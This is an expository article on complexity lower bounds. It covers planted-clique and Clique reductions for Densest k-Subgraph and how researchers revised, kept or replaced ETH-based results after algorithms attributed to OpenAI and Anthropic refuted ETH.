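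The simplest version reduces from Clique. Given a graph G, it creates one set for each edge of G. Let m = k(k−1)/2 be the number of edges in a k-clique, and let h ≥ m. The reduction colors the vertices of G with 2h colors in several ways, so that for any 2h vertices, some coloring gives them all different colors. It then lists every graph H that has the colors as its vertices, at most h edges, and no k-clique. Each pair of a coloring and a listed graph H becomes an element. The set for edge uv covers this element if u and v have the same color in that coloring or if their colors are not adjacent in H.

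If G has a k-clique, the m sets for its edges cover everything. In any coloring, either two clique vertices have the same color, or the clique uses k different colors. In the second case, two of these colors are not adjacent in H, because H has no k-clique.

If G has no k-clique, no h sets cover all the elements. Any h edges have at most 2h endpoints, and some coloring gives these endpoints different colors. Replacing each endpoint with its color turns the h edges into a bad graph H, and none of the sets for these edges covers the element for this coloring and H. The smallest cover therefore has either at most m sets or more than h. There are 2^(O(h log h)) bad graphs, so h can be about log n/log log n while the instance stays polynomial in size.

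Under ETH, Guruswami and Ren also ruled out f(k)·n^(o(k/log k)) time by reducing from a different problem. The refutation of ETH leaves that bound unsupported. But the reduction from Clique only squares the parameter, so the k×k Clique Hypothesis rules out f(k)·n^(o(√k)) time for the same approximation factor.

### Planted cliques

Some of the strongest bounds for Densest k-Subgraph come from the planted clique problem and never depended on 3-SAT. In a random graph on n vertices where each pair is an edge with probability 1/2, the largest clique typically has about 2 log₂ n vertices. The planted clique problem is to distinguish such graphs from random graphs with a much larger clique added. An algorithm can do this in n^(O(log n)) time by guessing O(log n) vertices of the planted clique and checking whether their common neighbors form a clique.

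*The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm, 2021) conjectures that the n^(O(log n)) running time for detecting planted cliques is optimal up to a constant in the exponent. Precisely, the Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis (SPCH) is that, for some δ between 0 and 1/2, no n^(o(log n))-time algorithm can tell, with error probability at most 1/3, whether a random graph contains a planted clique of n^δ vertices. The new satisfiability algorithms do not directly contradict the SPCH, because their 2^(o(n)) time bound for finding a largest clique is much larger than n^(O(log n)).

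For Densest k-Subgraph, choosing any k/2 edges and taking their endpoints gives an O(k)-approximation. SPCH implies that no FPT algorithm achieves a factor of o(k), even when the graph contains a k-clique. Gap-ETH had implied this only for factors of k^(o(1)). SPCH also implies that a constant-factor approximation takes n^(Ω(k)) time, while the lower bound from Gap-ETH was n^(Ω(log k)).

The proof takes random sets of ℓ vertices from the original graph as the vertices of a new graph, and joins two sets if their union is a clique. The sets inside a planted clique form a clique in the new graph. Without a planted clique, a group of k sets with many edges between them would require on the order of ℓ² edges of the original graph for each edge between the sets. Since each original edge is present with probability 1/2, dense groups are extremely unlikely. Manurangsi's reduction from 3-SAT has no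 such randomness and relies on counting bicliques, which gives a smaller gap.

These results also give bounds for Clique. A clique of q vertices has about q²/2 edges, so adding any k − q vertices to it gives a (k²/q²)-approximation for Densest k-Subgraph, up to lower-order terms. Therefore, under SPCH, no FPT algorithm can find cliques whose size grows faster than √k, and finding k/2 vertices of a k-clique takes n^(Ω(k)) time. The running-time bound is stronger than the one ETH gave. The bound on clique size is stronger than the one from FPT ≠ W[1] but weaker than the one from Gap-ETH, because it does not rule out finding cliques of k^0.4 vertices.

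The evidence for planted clique hypotheses comes partly from proofs about restricted kinds of algorithms. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) lists statistical query algorithms, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares relaxations, a powerful family of convex optimization methods. For these relaxations, n^(Θ(log n)) time is provably optimal. But such proofs do not cover every algebraic method. For example, Gaussian elimination easily solves systems of random parity equations on which sum-of-squares relaxations fail.

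Like Szeider's hypothesis, the Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis (SPCH) is risky because it fixes the exponent up to a constant factor, so an n^(log n/log log n) algorithm would refute it. Such an algorithm would not refute the older Planted Clique Hypothesis, which excludes only polynomial-time algorithms. Alon and coauthors showed that the older hypothesis rules out every polynomial-time constant-factor approximation for Densest k-Subgraph.

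## How researchers revised, withdrew or kept their published results

Journals retract papers whose results are unreliable, and the failure of ETH does not make a proof that assumes ETH unreliable. The statement "if ETH, then B" is false only if ETH is true and B is false, so every such statement is true now that ETH is known to be false. For example, the theorem that Vertex Cover has no 2^(o(n)) algorithm if ETH holds is still correct, even though such algorithms now exist.

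The theorem has also become vacuous, since any statement of the form "if ETH, then ..." is now true, including "if ETH, then Vertex Cover has a 2^(o(n)) algorithm". The reduction in its proof is still useful because it relates the running times of two problems without assuming ETH. Since the theorem is not false, an author who wants to correct the record doesn't have to withdraw it. A new version with a different premise can fix misleading remarks that leave out the premise, such as a claim that some algorithm is optimal.

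### Revised papers

Manurangsi published a revised version of the paper on Densest k-Subgraph on 27 October, the day after OpenAI's announcement. The previous version, from April 2017, had "ETH-Hardness" in its title. The new title has "Almost-ETH-Hardness," and the new theorem assumes Weak ETH and rules out a slightly smaller approximation ratio.

The preprint server keeps both versions under one identifier, so readers can no longer tell which theorem a citation refers to unless it includes a version number. Brunner and colleagues list the 2017 and 2026 versions as separate references and cite each for its own result.

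Researchers can also reuse an old paper without revising it. Bonnet's paper on the hardness of computing treewidth appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2026, with "tight ETH lower bound" in its title. Brunner and colleagues took the reduction for their SH version of the bound directly from the published article.

### New papers that list what the refutation supersedes

Some researchers were about to publish algorithms that the refutation had superseded. Gaspers, one of them, kept these results in the paper but separated them from the others. The introduction has a table of the unaffected bounds, and the superseded bounds come later, with an explanation of how the new algorithms achieve them. The paper's main theorems, about the pathwidth of sparse graphs, do not depend on any hypothesis.

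*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* includes a similar check and reports no known subexponential algorithm for any problem in its two main tables. Most of these problems require a connected solution. The exception is Paired Domination, which asks for a dominating set that splits into adjacent pairs. Its natural formula stores each vertex's partner and, like the one for connectivity, needs about n log n variables.

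Both lists soon went out of date, because counting arguments gave subexponential algorithms for some problems on each. Both papers had described their lists as what was known at the time.

### New papers that start from another premise

In *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues (2026) chose a premise that the new algorithms leave open. They study strong backdoors, sets of variables that leave an easy formula however their values are fixed. A formula is easy here if its incidence graph, which joins each variable to the clauses that contain it, has no cycles.

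In the formula (x or y or z) and (¬x or y or ¬z), every variable occurs in both clauses, so the incidence graph has cycles. Setting x to either value satisfies one clause and leaves the other, which has no cycle on its own. The set {x} is therefore a strong backdoor. With a strong backdoor of k variables, one can decide whether a formula is satisfiable by solving at most 2^k easy formulas.

Bilyk and colleagues find a strong backdoor of at most k variables, if one exists, in 2^(2^(O(k))) time multiplied by the length of the formula. Their algorithm works whenever no clause contains both a variable and its negation, and answers a question that had been open for more than a decade. They also prove that reducing the dependence on k to 2^(2^(o(k))) would give a 2^(o(n/log n)) algorithm for 3-SAT. Such an algorithm would once have contradicted ETH. Writing a few days after the announcements, they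 point out that it would now be faster than the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their lower bound assumes that no such algorithm exists.

That assumption is stronger than SH, so it is riskier. To refute it, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent by more than a factor of log n, and the October algorithms reduce it by a factor of roughly √log n. With a hidden constant of 1, their exponent is about 0.13n at n = 2^10000, while n/log n is 0.0001n. The paper's other lower bound never depended on ETH. It is W[1]-hardness for the version in which the remaining incidence graph may have treewidth up to t, for any fixed t ≥ 2.

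Bartlmae, who replaced Gap-ETH with Weak ETH just before publishing a lower bound for Euclidean Steiner trees, also argues that the reduction is still evidence that the problem is hard. A faster approximation scheme would give a faster algorithm for the gap version of 3-SAT, and the October algorithms needed sophisticated algebra to solve that version faster. This evidence is weaker than that of Bilyk and colleagues, because a slight speedup for Steiner trees would refute Gap-ETH again, but the resulting 3-SAT algorithm might be no faster than the October ones. Bartlmae leaves open whether some hypothesis consistent with the new algorithms implies the full bound that Gap-ETH would have given.

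*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* responds to the refutations by proving lower bounds that depend on no hypothesis, so no future algorithm can overturn them. SETH had implied that finding a dominating set of k vertices takes about n^k time. The paper proves that, for every δ > 0, circuits of any fixed depth need at least n^(k−δ) gates to solve this problem on large graphs. The exponent is the same as under SETH, but the result applies only to constant-depth circuits.

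### A textbook on lower bounds

MIT Press published *Computational Intractability: A Guide to Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, by Erik Demaine, William Gasarch and Mohammad Hajiaghayi, in 2026. Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, referred readers to the book on 28 October for details on the consequences of ETH and SETH, but called it "badly timed."

The refutation leaves the book's unconditional material intact. Brunner and colleagues, whose group includes Demaine, still cite it for Schaefer's theorem.

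Gasarch responded on 1 November in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) by publishing a text he had written about two years earlier. It gives two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP: many people have failed to find a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability, and such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time. Gasarch found the second reason more compelling and wished that ETH had a comparable theorem behind it. The equivalences for SNP came closest but cover only part of NP.

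### Advice on salvaging old arguments

By 27 October, someone had asked on Theoretical Computer Science Stack Exchange how to salvage arguments that assume ETH. Lampis answered that day that many of the bounds survive under Weak ETH, and added the caveat about logarithmic factors that afternoon in a comment on Scott Aaronson's blog. Anyone following this advice has to find the blowup exponent of the original reduction.

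Gasarch suggested a weaker replacement, that for some constant c between 0 and 1, 3-SAT has no O(2^(n^c)) algorithm. Because c can be very small, this is much harder to refute than SH, but it also gives much weaker bounds. For Hamiltonian Cycle on planar graphs, it rules out only 2^(n^a) time for some unspecified a > 0. Gasarch also saw good news in the refutation, since problems whose lower bounds assumed ETH may now have faster algorithms.

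The replacement hypotheses have confusing names. Lokshtanov used "Weak ETH" in 2017, on the same Stack Exchange site, for essentially the hypothesis that Gasarch proposed. Carmosino and coauthors used the name in 2021 for a conjecture about finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function. A theorem "under Weak ETH" can therefore mean three different things unless the paper states the hypothesis in full. Molter adds a footnote about the competing names.

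Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the replacement. Bartlmae notes that whether Weak ETH is a reasonable hypothesis is itself under debate.

### WIRED's headline and the reply

On 29 October, WIRED published an article by Isabella Ward headlined "An AI breakthrough has made decades of computer science research 'irrelevant'." Brunner and colleagues quote the headline and reply that many lower bounds based on ETH survive under SH with slightly smaller exponents. In their abstract, they write that the "hundreds if not thousands" of such bounds do not need to change much.

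Their main table has 19 rows of old bounds and their replacements, and it allows a rough test of both claims. The rows fall into three groups.

| What happened to the ETH bound | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A new algorithm beats it, and SH restores a slightly weaker bound | 5 | 3-SAT, Vertex Cover |
| It is unsupported, and SH restores almost the same bound | 10 | Planar Hamiltonian Cycle, Euclidean Traveling Salesman |
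| It is unsupported, and SH loses a logarithmic factor that mattered | 4 | Graph Homomorphism, Chromatic Number by treewidth |

All 19 replacement bounds use reductions from the existing literature, sometimes with small additions. The October algorithms also rely on that literature for the sparsification lemma.

"Not much" describes the first 15 rows fairly but is too optimistic for the other four. For Chromatic Number, Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh had used an elaborate argument to show that the exponent must grow like t log t at treewidth t. Under SH, the standard reduction from 3-SAT to 3-Coloring already gives the bound in the table, because a graph's treewidth is smaller than its number of vertices, so the elaborate part of the proof, which explained the logarithm, adds nothing. It becomes useful again only if one assumes the k×k Clique Hypothesis or FPT ≠ W[1].

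Readers also cannot estimate from the table what fraction of the whole literature survives, because Brunner and colleagues chose its rows to illustrate their method. It leaves out results that SH does not repair, such as the proof of the Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis from ETH. Bartlmae describes many questions about optimality as open again, including whether the known approximation schemes for Euclidean Traveling Salesman are the best possible.

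WIRED's headline is more accurate about algorithms than about lower bounds. Researchers spent decades lowering the base of the exponential for problems such as Independent Set and Vertex Cover, and a 2^(o(n)) algorithm is asymptotically faster than all the algorithms they found. But the older algorithms are still the better choice in practice.
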